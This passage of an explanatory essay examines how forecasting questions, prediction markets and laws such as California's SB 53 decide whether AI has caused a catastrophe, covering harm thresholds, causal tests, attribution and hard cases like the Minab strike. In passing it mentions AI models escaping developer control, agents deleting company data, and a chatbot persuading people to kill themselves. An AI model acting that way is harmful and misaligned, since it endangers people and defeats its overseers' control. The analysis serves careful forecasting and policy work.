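# Whether AI has yet caused a catastrophe, and how predictions of one have fared

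## The question, and how forecasting questions work

An AI catastrophe is an event in which an AI system causes more than a stated amount of harm. People have predicted a first one for years, and by 2026 they no longer agreed on whether it had already happened.

In September 2026 Branko Marcetic, writing in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), called AI "directly responsible" for a mass loss of innocent life in war. His most recent example was the American missile strike that killed more than a hundred children at a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February. Wilkins (2026), in *It Turns Out the US Military Really Did Use AI*, made the narrower claim that US Central Command used AI to conduct the same strike. Much of the argument fails to distinguish between using AI in a strike and AI causing the deaths.

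Expert panels still forecast such an event as something yet to happen. About three months after the Minab strike, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Panelists who counted the strike as such an event would have had little reason to answer as low as 62%, unless they took the question to cover only later events.

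### Size, cause and attribution

Marcetic and the panel could agree on every known fact about the strike and still give different answers, because the question has three parts.

The size of the harm is the easiest to check. A size threshold is the number of deaths or the amount of damage an event must reach to count, and people set it to suit their purpose. The institute's panel used a threshold of 50 deaths. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, another survey of experts, gave more than a million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm. Both used a threshold of $100 billion for damage.

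It is harder to decide whether AI caused an event or was merely present in it. The rule for deciding this is called a causal test. The strictest in common use is the but-for test, under which AI caused the event only if the event would not have happened without it. A looser test might require only that AI contributed to the event, or made it faster or more likely.

Attribution is a public finding, by a named body and on stated evidence, that AI caused the event. It can be missing even when AI did cause the event, for instance because the only body with the evidence has not published it.

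An event can satisfy one part and fail another. The Minab strike clears a threshold of 50 deaths. On cause, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence behind the strike but turned it into decisions faster. Whether that is enough depends on the test. On attribution, the Pentagon's review was still unreleased when *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed press accounts of it. Conversely, if crash investigators publicly trace one death to a fault in a car's driving software, the event satisfies cause and attribution but falls below any threshold anyone has proposed for a catastrophe.

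Public logs of AI harm do not establish whether AI caused an event. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported AI harms, has an entry for the strike, but an entry means only that somebody reported a connection. The headline of one article filed under it is a complaint that AI "got the blame".

Arguments about AI catastrophe use three terms for events of different severity. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, however small. A near miss is an event in which an AI system almost caused harm but something stopped it. In one case, which Jacobin took from CNN, American officials called off the boarding of a Chinese ship after realising that a chatbot had invented its nuclear cargo. A catastrophe is an event that meets a stated size threshold and a stated test of AI's causal role.

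Official labels do not match these exactly. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that sorts news stories about AI into incidents and hazards. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) classes the school strike as an incident because AI sped up and informed decisions that humans made. This is a test of contribution, which is much easier to pass than the but-for test. "Hazard" is broader than "near miss" because it covers any use of AI that could plausibly lead to harm where nobody has confirmed any. OECD's *Trump Claims AI-Generated Images May Fabricate Evidence of Minab School Attack* (2026) applies it to the mere suggestion that someone had faked pictures. An AI system wrote the explanations for both labels, so neither label has much authority as a finding.

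Forecasting questions also differ in which causes they count. A malfunction is an AI system behaving in a way its operators did not intend, as when software that controls a power grid shuts the grid down for no good reason. Misuse is a person doing harm with an AI system that works as asked, such as a criminal who asks for help writing a virus and gets it. Many questions count only one of the two. One question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, concerns an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" that kills at least 1,000 people or does $200 billion of damage before 2032. If a terrorist killed 10,000 people with a chatbot's competent help, the answer would not become yes, because that would be misuse.

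Some cases are hard to classify as either malfunction or misuse. For example, a targeting tool might process out-of-date intelligence exactly as designed, and officers might trust the result too much without intending to misuse the tool. Question writers need to decide in advance how to count such cases, but often they don't.

### What a forecasting question is

A forecasting question concerns a future event and is precise enough that people can put a probability on it now and check the answer later. It has set dates for when forecasting opens, when it closes, and when the answer should be known. One example is Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023). LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots. For the answer to be yes, the attack had to use them "in some important way" and occur before 2025. The question opened on 28 September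 2023 and drew 132 forecasters. The answer was no, and the community forecast stood at 0.4% when the question closed on 31 December 2024.

"Some important way" could mean almost anything, so a question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. If two people read the criteria carefully and still disagree about what they are predicting, their forecasts cannot sensibly be combined, and one of them will score badly through no fault of their own.

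Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* offer a test for whether a question's criteria are tight enough, which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The test is whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitively whether the event happened. One of the guidelines' examples of a question that struggles with this test is whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators", since a clairvoyant could watch it happen and still not know how to answer. Questions about AI causing a disaster run the same risk when they don't state what counts as causing it.

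The person or body that applies the criteria and declares the answer is called the resolver. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve questions. Besides yes and no, they can declare a question Ambiguous, when it is unclear what happened, or Annulled, when the facts are clear but the question's wording does not allow for them. Neither outcome counts towards anyone's score. For the questions it considers most important, Metaculus can name a Resolution Council of one or more people, whose judgement settles the answer.

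Three of the site's working rules bear directly on disaster questions:

- The guidelines generally reject a question that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Working out what part AI played in a mass-casualty event takes investigators months.
- Metaculus acknowledges that a heavy burden of proof, or the need for a lot of research to establish that something happened, tips a question towards no. A disaster that AI really caused, with no published inquiry behind it, could therefore go down as a no.
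- When a question concerns the first occurrence of something and it turns out to have occurred already, the resolution can fail altogether. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature, discovered that the feature already existed, and resolved the question as Ambiguous. A question about the "first" AI catastrophe is exposed to the same trouble if Marcetic is right.

### Four sources of forecasts

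Metaculus users enter a probability, without betting, and can revise it as often as they like. The site publishes a median of everyone's forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. A few extreme forecasts barely move the median, and the site hides it for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones.

Manifold is a prediction market where people use play money called mana to trade shares in outcomes, and the price of a share serves as the probability. As Manifold's *FAQ* explains, a share in the correct outcome pays one mana, so a trader who thinks an event has a 60% chance and sees a price of 50% expects to gain 0.1 mana per share. Buying pushes the price up until other traders disagree. In a market with few traders and little money, one large bet can shift the price a long way, so the probability shown may reflect one person's opinion.

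The bigger difference from Metaculus is that the creator of a Manifold market resolves it, using their own judgement if they want to. Moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances. So the written criteria matter a lot. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has reasonably careful ones. Each death counts as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths meet the $1 billion threshold. The incident must follow directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output, and it "should not have happened if the AI wasn't involved", which is a but-for test. A trader still has to guess how the creator would apply that test to a case like Minab.

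Participants in surveyed panels are invited. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 62% figure, recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy. It reweighted the answers in case people with certain views had been more willing to take part. It also surveyed members of the public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The headline figure for each group is normally the median answer.

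Panellists see the resolution criteria before they answer, and on questions that resolve soon enough, their pay depends partly on accuracy. Murphy and colleagues insist on detailed criteria because, without them, forecasters with opposite views can each claim to have been right. Even so, they had to drop a question about AI in schools because too many people had misread it. Nobody can grade a forecast about 2050 until 2050 unless a qualifying event happens sooner. The best Murphy and colleagues can do in the meantime is give more weight to the distant forecasts of people who do well on nearer questions.

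Individual commentators, the fourth source, often publish a list of predictions for the coming year and score it themselves at the end. One commentator predicted the first "real AI safety incident", and a Manifold user opened a market on the prediction, to be resolved by the commentator's own verdict. A trader objected that, with stricter criteria and an independent judge, they would gladly bet the probability down to 20%. The commentator had also written that the incident would very likely be neutralised before it did any real harm, so the prediction could come true through a near miss, without AI having caused a disaster.

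Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. He also complained that prediction markets and Metaculus keep catching people out through "gaming resolution criteria", and a better forecaster, whether human or AI, does not fix a badly written question.

### Scoring a forecast

The commonest measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

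Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 40% forecast scores (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if the event does not happen and (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if it does. Scores are then averaged over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and the pooled forecast on Metaculus averaged 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021.

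Squaring the difference makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the true chance of an event is q. The score a forecaster should expect from answering p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Not every sensible-looking rule has it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* take the obvious alternative of awarding points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened, and try it on the chance of rolling a six. The honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% earns 0.80.

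Metaculus uses scores based on the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. These scores are also proper, but they penalize misplaced certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

Under either rule, a single question gives very little evidence of a forecaster's skill, and the problem is worst for rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe next year is 2%, and one forecaster answers 2% while another answers 5%. If no catastrophe happens, their squared errors are 0.0004 and 0.0025, a negligible difference. If one does happen, the errors are about 0.96 and 0.90, so the forecaster who misjudged the risk gets the better score.

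## How much harm makes an event a catastrophe

Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant malfunctions and causes an explosion that kills 120 people and does $300 million of damage. People could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the explosion was a catastrophe. The death toll is more than twice the minimum in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel question. The explosion ranks one level below catastrophic on the severity scale in MIT's survey. Under an OECD definition, whether it counts as a catastrophe depends on how well the nearest town copes.

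### Thresholds in forecasting questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. That death threshold is one of the lowest in use.

Manifold's market on a major AI incident and a Metaculus question about AI malfunctions before 2032 both set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion. The Metaculus question uses 2021 dollars, so its threshold in 2026 money is more like $1.2 billion. An early draft of that question appears in *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose writer was looking for "fire-alarm scenarios", including events that would make the wider public notice the risks of AI. That helps explain why the threshold is so low. Harm on this scale would make headlines around the world, but most countries could absorb it.

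The other Metaculus question on AI malfunctions, with its threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, is a larger version of this one.

MIT's threshold of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion is the top level of a five-level scale, which MIT FutureTech has published in full. "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 deaths, or $1 million to $100 million of damage. "Severe" harm means 100 to a million deaths, or $100 million to $10 billion of damage, so the plant explosion is on the same level as an event that kills 900,000 people. The experts considered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy, and used whichever was worst, so a global loss of privacy would count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

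The scale also has no level for amounts between $10 billion and $100 billion. The White House put the cost of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, at about $10 billion, so a slightly more costly attack would not fit any level.

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) has by far the highest threshold, a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years, or roughly 800 million people. A second LEAP question, on almost the same scale, was about a catastrophe that, within five years, kills over a tenth of those who were living when the five years began. Births can offset deaths under Metaculus' wording but not under LEAP's.

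### Definitions in law

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property (text archived in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

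Size alone is not enough. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The plant explosion does enough harm to qualify, but it probably doesn't meet the rest of the law's definition, because the software that runs a chemical plant is unlikely to be a frontier model. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful American military strike doesn't qualify however many people it kills.

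*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that, after an amendment, the act has the same definition as California's law. An earlier version from the New York State Senate defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, and a California State Assembly committee considered a draft with a threshold of more than 100. Legislators in both states later cut the number of people roughly in half but kept the $1 billion threshold.

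The two laws are unusual in counting injuries. A train crash that killed five people and seriously injured 60 would meet the harm threshold in both laws but fall below the death threshold in every forecasting question above.

The closest category to a catastrophe in the EU's AI Act is a "serious incident". Article 3(49), quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition gives no amount of money, so someone has to judge how much damage is serious. A threshold of one death makes sense for deciding what must be reported to the authorities under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 73*, but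 it is far too low to identify catastrophes.

The OECD defines an AI disaster without a numerical threshold. Globaia's *The Risks*, an online catalogue of AI failures, restates the definitions that the OECD published in May 2024. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The incident is serious if somebody dies or the harm is comparably grave. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and tests or exceeds its capacity to cope. An explosion that killed 120 people could therefore be a disaster near a small town, where it might overwhelm every hospital, but a serious incident in a large city that could handle it.

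The table compares these rules and applies each one to the plant explosion, looking only at size.

| Rule | Deaths | Money | Dollars per death | 120 deaths and $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident | 1 | No figure | None | Yes |
| OECD, serious incident | 1 | No figure | None | Yes |
| OECD, disaster | No figure | No figure | None | Depends on the place |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
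| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion | About $20 million | Yes |
| Manifold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| Metaculus, smaller question | 100 | $1 billion (2021) | $10 million | Yes |
| Metaculus, larger question | 1,000 | $200 billion (2021) | $200 million | No |
| MIT FutureTech, catastrophic | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | About $100,000 | No, "severe" |
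| Metaculus, Ragnarök | A tenth of humanity in five years | None | None | No |

### What each rule implies a death is worth

When a threshold is set as either a number of deaths or an amount of money, dividing the money by the deaths gives the implied exchange rate between them. That rate is about $100,000 per death in MIT's survey and $2 billion per death in LEAP's question, 20,000 times as much.

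Manifold's rate of $10 million per death seems to be the only one chosen deliberately, since it appears explicitly in the market's rules. US federal agencies use a similar figure, somewhat above $10 million, when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the lives it would save. The other rates are probably by-products of picking round numbers. On MIT's scale, the rate falls from $1 million per death at the bottom of the "Severe" category (100 deaths or $100 million) to $10,000 per death at the top (a million deaths or $10 billion).

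The rule's exchange rate of $2 billion per death matters even if nobody believes a life is worth that much, because it determines which threshold a given kind of event reaches first. If an accident grows while its damage per death stays the same, it will reach the death threshold first if that damage is below $2 billion per death, and the money threshold first if it is above.

The plant explosion did $2.5 million of damage per death. At that ratio, a smaller accident of the same kind would satisfy LEAP's question at 50 deaths, with only $125 million of damage. To be catastrophic on MIT's scale, it would have to do $100 billion of damage, which would mean about 40,000 deaths, 800 times as many as LEAP's question requires.

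In practice, LEAP's question is mostly about deaths. A plane crash or a missile strike could meet its threshold, while a cyberattack that killed nobody would have to cost about ten times as much as NotPetya. A little surprisingly, the panel most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, ahead of military systems and transport accidents. Perhaps the panellists were thinking of people who would die when hospitals lost power. They may also have chosen the risks that worried them most without checking them against the threshold.

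Under MIT's threshold, by contrast, the first event to qualify through deaths or damage would probably do so because of economic damage. A single hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, but few events short of a major war or a pandemic kill a million people.

A bad enough computer outage could satisfy the $1 billion rules without any casualties. Someone who expects the first AI catastrophe to be an outage and someone who expects it to be a military accident could therefore both be right, under different rules.

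Manifold's market also adds deaths and damage together. An accident that killed 80 people and did $250 million of damage would total $1.05 billion and qualify, but it would miss both of Metaculus's thresholds.

### What counts as damage

Damage is harder to count than deaths, and the largest disagreement is about whether to include falls in share prices. The total value of shares can change by more than any of these thresholds in a day, so a rule that included those changes would mostly measure investor sentiment.

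In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive a leading index of US share prices down by about 9%, much of it within minutes. Prices regained most of the loss that afternoon. Manifold's rules give this crash as an example of an event that does not qualify, because it was temporary and "zero-sum". People who bought shares at the bottom gained what the sellers lost.

If a fall in share prices counted as harm, the first AI catastrophe would have been the successful release of a model by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. When the company's chatbot went viral in January 2025, technology shares lost roughly $1 trillion in value, ten times the $100 billion threshold that LEAP and MIT use. Investors had begun to doubt that AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed, so they lowered their expectations of future profits. The AI system had not malfunctioned, nobody had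 misused it, and no factories or data centres had been damaged.

California and New York both have laws that exclude losses in share value from the damage they count. AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 states that "loss of value of equity does not count as damage", and the New York State Senate's text has nearly the same sentence. Without the exclusion, these losses could count as property damage, because both laws define property to include intangible property.

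Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* covers incidents in 2026 that do more than $100 million of damage, including "economic harm from market disruptions". That threshold is low for market losses, because $100 million is only 0.01% of the value of a $1 trillion company, and its shares can move that much in seconds. The market's background notes mention a chatbot whose single wrong answer erased $100 billion of shareholder value within hours. An AI system wrote the market's description, which may be why nobody noticed the problem.

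Excluding all market losses would leave out some lasting harm. If AI trading programs caused a crash that bankrupted banks and pension funds, people would lose savings and jobs that did not come back when prices recovered. Manifold's rules for the $1 billion market might count these losses, because they exclude market swings only "generally". The two state laws exclude only the loss of share value, so a lost bank deposit might still count. A better rule would count lasting financial losses and subtract whatever one trader won from another.

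It is also unclear whether lost business counts as damage. An AI-led cyberattack that takes down a service as widely used as Gmail can qualify for the $1 billion market, even though the outage may not damage any property. Under SB 53, a court might have to decide whether a day of lost sales is "damage to, or loss of, property".

### One event or many

All 120 people in the plant explosion died in the same place on the same day, but many harms from AI will be more scattered. Most of these questions and laws try to exclude scattered harms with a single-event rule, which requires the harm to come from one event so that nobody can add up many small harms. Manifold's $1 billion market does not count cumulative damage from multiple incidents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have the same rule in the words "a single incident".

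It is difficult to decide what counts as one event. One of Manifold's examples of a qualifying incident is a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves. Those people might die in different homes over many months, connected only by the chatbot. If their deaths count as one event, the deaths of 100 patients after errors by the same medical AI probably should too. A commenter on Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable* raised a nearly identical case and asked whether an AI would have to blow up an office building instead.

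Another approach is to measure harm over a time window instead of per event. One of the forecasting questions in Carlini's *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) uses a window of three days. In the version reproduced in Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, the forecaster estimates X in the statement that AI will cause "X thousand deaths, or X billion dollars in damage" within that time. This equates one death with $1 million of damage. The plant explosion would score 0.3, because on this scale its $300 million of damage counts for more than its 120 deaths.

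A time window is easy to apply, but it fits slow disasters badly. If an engineered virus killed a million people over a year, only its worst three days would count. A window can also add together unrelated harms. Under Manifold's version of the question, every death for which a self-driving car is at fault counts towards the total. The World Health Organization puts road deaths at about 1.2 million a year, or roughly 10,000 every three days. If self-driving cars did all the world's driving and caused a tenth as many deaths, they would save about a million lives a year but still kill about 1,000 people every three days, so X would be 1 in any ordinary week.

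Longer windows make this problem worse. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* combines deadly incidents from different AI systems if they happen within 365 days. MIT FutureTech asked experts how much harm each risk would cause over five years, without requiring that the harm come from one event. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless described the study's catastrophic outcome as "an event". That description would exclude a million deaths in separate accidents, which could fit the question the experts answered.

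Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* has ended up with two conflicting rules for counting deaths. Its written criteria require "one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents". A trader then raised the case of a large fleet of self-driving cars, safer than human drivers, whose occasional fatal crashes eventually add up to 1,000 deaths. The market's creator replied that this would count, so anyone who had already bet on no based on the written criteria would have had good reason to complain.

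There is a serious case for adding up small harms, because a thousand separate deaths are as bad for the people who die as a thousand deaths at once. AI is also more likely than most technologies to cause scattered harm from a common source, because millions of people can use copies of the same model. A flaw in a medical model could kill one patient in each of a thousand hospitals, and under a strict single-event rule those deaths would not count as a catastrophe.

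The main argument against adding up scattered deaths is that a running total always grows, so if a technology is used widely enough for long enough, its total will pass any threshold, even if the technology is making people safer. The total also depends on judging AI's role in each case, and small errors in those judgements add up. Finally, unlike scattered deaths, a sudden disaster can overwhelm hospitals and emergency services. The OECD's definition of a disaster is based on the capacity to cope, although Globaia's restatement allows a disaster to be either "localised and immediate or widespread and prolonged".

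Scattered harm is best measured by the deaths AI causes minus the deaths it prevents. A threshold for the gross total is not very informative for a technology that a billion people use. The single-event rule better suits the question of whether AI has caused a catastrophe, because it is closer to what most people mean by the word. Question writers who adopt it should state in advance whether repeated failures from the same flaw count as one event.

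Suppose the 120 people in the plant example had instead died one at a time, in accidents at 120 different plants over two years, because all the plants used the same faulty software. LEAP's and Metaculus' questions both refer to "an event", so the deaths probably wouldn't count under either. They probably wouldn't meet the size test in SB 53 either. The creator of Manifold's $1 billion market would have to decide whether the deaths were more like the chatbot suicides or more like separate incidents. Under the EU's definition, there would have been 120 serious incidents.

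## What it means for AI to have caused it

People who write forecasting questions disagree about what counts as AI causing a catastrophe at least as much as they disagree about how large it must be. If a bridge designed by an AI collapsed, two of the best-known questions could easily resolve in opposite ways.

### How question writers word their tests

Manifold's *Who will release the first model to be credibly accused*, a market on whose model will first be credibly accused of causing at least 100 deaths, probably has the loosest wording. Any causal mechanism that isn't "too butterfly-effect-y" counts, as long as someone can trace specific deaths to the model. If an attacker used a modified version of Meta's Llama 2, the market's creator would normally hold Meta responsible.

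Manifold's *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident* is close to the opposite extreme. The answer is yes only if an official investigation finds that AI directly caused an accident that killed 500 people. The answer is no if AI was "only a contributing factor", if human error was the main cause, or if somebody caused the deaths on purpose.

Most tests fall between these two. The question by Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, requires the AI system to be "the primary cause of the deaths or damage". Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* reproduces his explanation that people can think of the primary cause as whoever is "legally (or morally) at fault". If an AI system designs a bridge and no human reviews the design, a collapse counts. It does not count if a human engineer works with an AI system known to make mistakes, then reviews the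 design and signs off on it, because the engineer is at fault.

Metaculus' two questions on AI malfunctions instead require that the event "involve an AI system behaving unexpectedly", according to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a LessWrong post that compares forecasts of such events. The questions exclude misuse and disasters that resulted from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI properly. So whoever resolves them has to judge the conduct of the people around the AI system as well as the system's behavior.

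Oleg Eterevsky, who created Manifold's $1 billion market, combined a but-for test with a list of examples. These events would qualify if they did enough harm:

- An aircraft crashes with an AI as its pilot.
- A building that an AI designed collapses.
- Military hardware under AI control makes a strike that its operators did not intend, and the strike would not have happened under manual direction.
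- An AI leads a cyberattack that would have been impossible without it.

Eterevsky called harm from deepfakes and AI-generated libel "a bit of a grey area". He would count the harm if people started a campaign that an AI largely ran, but not if they simply used AI as a tool, as they might use Photoshop. For cases in between, he planned to resolve the market as N/A, which cancels the trades. One trader objected that this would take back the profits of people who had traded well, and asked him to resolve such cases to a percentage instead. Eterevsky was willing to consider 50%, but thought anything finer would be too subjective.

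In February 2025 he clarified how his market treats a disaster that a human deliberately uses AI to cause. The event qualifies if the human gives the order and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the human keeps overall control and uses the AI only as a research assistant. The market therefore has a control test as well as a but-for test, and an event can pass one without passing the other.

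Some newer markets focus on what the AI does without a human in between. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026* defines an agent as a language model, or something similar, that can execute commands or code. The agent's own action must do the damage, so damage from a human following its harmful suggestion does not count. People inside the company must have started the agent without meaning harm, but it doesn't matter how closely the agent followed their instructions.

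Manifold's market on a loss of control resolves to no if the system was "operating as designed (even if harmful)". If an agent deleted a company's customer records because someone had worded an instruction badly, the deletion could satisfy the agent market's causal test but fail this one. The loss-of-control market is not entirely consistent, though, because its definition of a loss of control includes AI that "behaves autonomously in harmful ways", which a system can do while operating as designed.

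Manifold's market on 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 is one of the few that explicitly count misuse. The use or misuse of an AI system must be "a primary cause" of the deaths, but it doesn't have to be the only one. Humans may share the responsibility, as long as the published findings don't attribute the primary cause solely to human error or to non-AI equipment. The AI must also have been part of the operation that killed people, for example by controlling a vehicle or by giving advice such as "safe to proceed" that someone followed.

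### Five hard cases

The table shows how seven tests apply to five cases. In two of them, a bridge collapses because an AI system made an error in designing it, and the only difference is whether a human engineer checked the design first. In the others, a terrorist gets help from a chatbot, AI-written code that a programmer approved causes an outage, and an AI-controlled weapon strikes a target its operators did not intend. Each event is assumed to do enough harm, meet the question's other conditions and involve a sufficiently advanced AI. Where a test does not address a case directly, the answer is an inference from the test's wording.

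| Test | Unchecked bridge | Checked bridge | Terrorist with a chatbot | Approved AI code | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test alone | Yes, if a human designer would have avoided the error | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the attack would have failed without the chatbot | Yes, if a human programmer would have avoided the bug | Yes, if human operators would not have struck the target |
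| Carlini | Yes | No | Probably no | Probably no | Depends on who was at fault |
| Metaculus, malfunction | Probably no | Yes, if the check was careful | No | Yes, if the review was careful | Yes, if the operators were careful |
| Manifold, $1 billion | Yes | Unclear | No, for an ordinary bomb | Probably no | Yes, if manual direction would have avoided it |
| Manifold, AI agent | No | No | No | No | Yes, if an agent fired it |
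| Manifold, loss of control | Probably no | Probably no | No | Probably no | Depends on whether it worked as designed |
| Manifold, 1,000 deaths | Probably yes | Yes, if the findings don't blame the engineer alone | Yes, if the chatbot's advice was a primary cause | Yes, if the findings don't blame the programmer alone | Yes |

Carlini's test and the Metaculus test disagree about both the bridge an engineer checked and the one nobody checked. Carlini asks who is responsible, and an engineer who signs off on an AI's design takes over responsibility for it from the AI. The Metaculus test requires an AI failure that careful people did not prevent, and a proper check is evidence that nobody was negligent. If a firm builds a bridge from an AI's design without checking it, a resolver would probably call that negligence, though this could change if AI designs became so reliable that good engineers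 stopped checking them.

The bridge example also shows a problem with using legal fault to explain the primary cause. If an unchecked bridge collapsed, a court would look for a person or company to hold liable, because software can't be a defendant. It would probably find the firm negligent for building from an unchecked design. Carlini's own example of a collapse that AI caused would then legally be the firm's fault. He presumably meant something closer to asking which decision was wrong and whether a human adopted it.

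#### Code that a person approved

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A trader suggested to Eterevsky that his event might already have happened, if ChatGPT or something like it had written the bug. There is no public evidence that it did. Eterevsky replied that if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code, he would be "hesitant to fully attribute the issue to the AI". He pointed out that many programmers use smart autocomplete, and nobody blames AI for the bugs in their code.

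This answer is hard to reconcile with his but-for test. If the AI had introduced a bug that the programmer would not have written, the outage would not have happened without AI, regardless of who approved the code. His comparison with autocomplete also fits a tool that finishes a line much better than one that writes a whole program for a person to skim.

The creator of the AI agent market faced the same issue when a trader asked about a billion-dollar bug from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The creator added a rule that the agent must act itself. Damage from its buggy code counts if the agent deploys the code on its own, but not if a human approves or deploys it. This rule is much easier to apply than Eterevsky's, but it leaves out a lot. One commenter wrote that it excluded most of the near misses they had been picturing.

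#### Help for an attacker

Matthew Livelsberger killed himself in a Tesla Cybertruck full of explosives, which blew up outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Fortune (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT's information came from the internet, so he could have found it another way. That makes it hard to say ChatGPT caused the explosion under a but-for test.

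In Manifold's market *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025*, the creator agreed with a trader that the bombing could be considered an AI safety incident. Official confirmation that AI was directly involved would be enough. The creator didn't require proof that an incident could not have happened without AI, because that would take "unreasonable amounts of speculation".

Eterevsky would not count an attack in which terrorists use ChatGPT to build a normal bomb that they could also have built from a manual, but he would count one in which ChatGPT invents a new type of bomb that makes a much bigger explosion. If the terrorists ask for the new design, choose the target and plan everything else themselves, the invention satisfies the but-for test, but his February 2025 clarification seems to exclude the attack because the AI never had overall control.

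#### A target nobody intended

For weapons, the answer often depends on what "unintended" means. Suppose officers approve a strike on a building because an AI system has identified it as a barracks, and it turns out to be a clinic. The missile hits the building they chose, but they did not intend to hit a clinic. The 2025 incidents market does not count a military system killing its "intended target" as an incident, and traders could argue for either reading. Eterevsky's rule has the same ambiguity. It also requires that the strike would not have happened under manual direction, so a resolver would have to decide whether a human analyst would have made the same mistake.

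### Problems with the but-for test

David Hume stated the idea behind the but-for test in 1748, when he wrote that one thing causes another where, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The philosopher David Lewis built a full theory of causation on this idea in 1973. Courts also use the test. It works well for most ordinary accidents, but less well for the kinds of cases that AI is likely to produce.

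Whether an AI caused a catastrophe depends partly on what would have replaced it. Imagine that lightning brings down an airliner with an AI pilot. The AI counts as a cause of the crash if the alternative was no pilot, because the plane would have stayed on the ground, but not if the alternative was a human pilot, because the plane would have crashed anyway. Eterevsky specifies manual direction as the alternative for a military strike, but he doesn't specify one for an aircraft. A human doing the same job is usually the sensible comparison, although humans couldn't do some jobs, such as checking millions of bank transactions a second.

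#### Several sufficient causes

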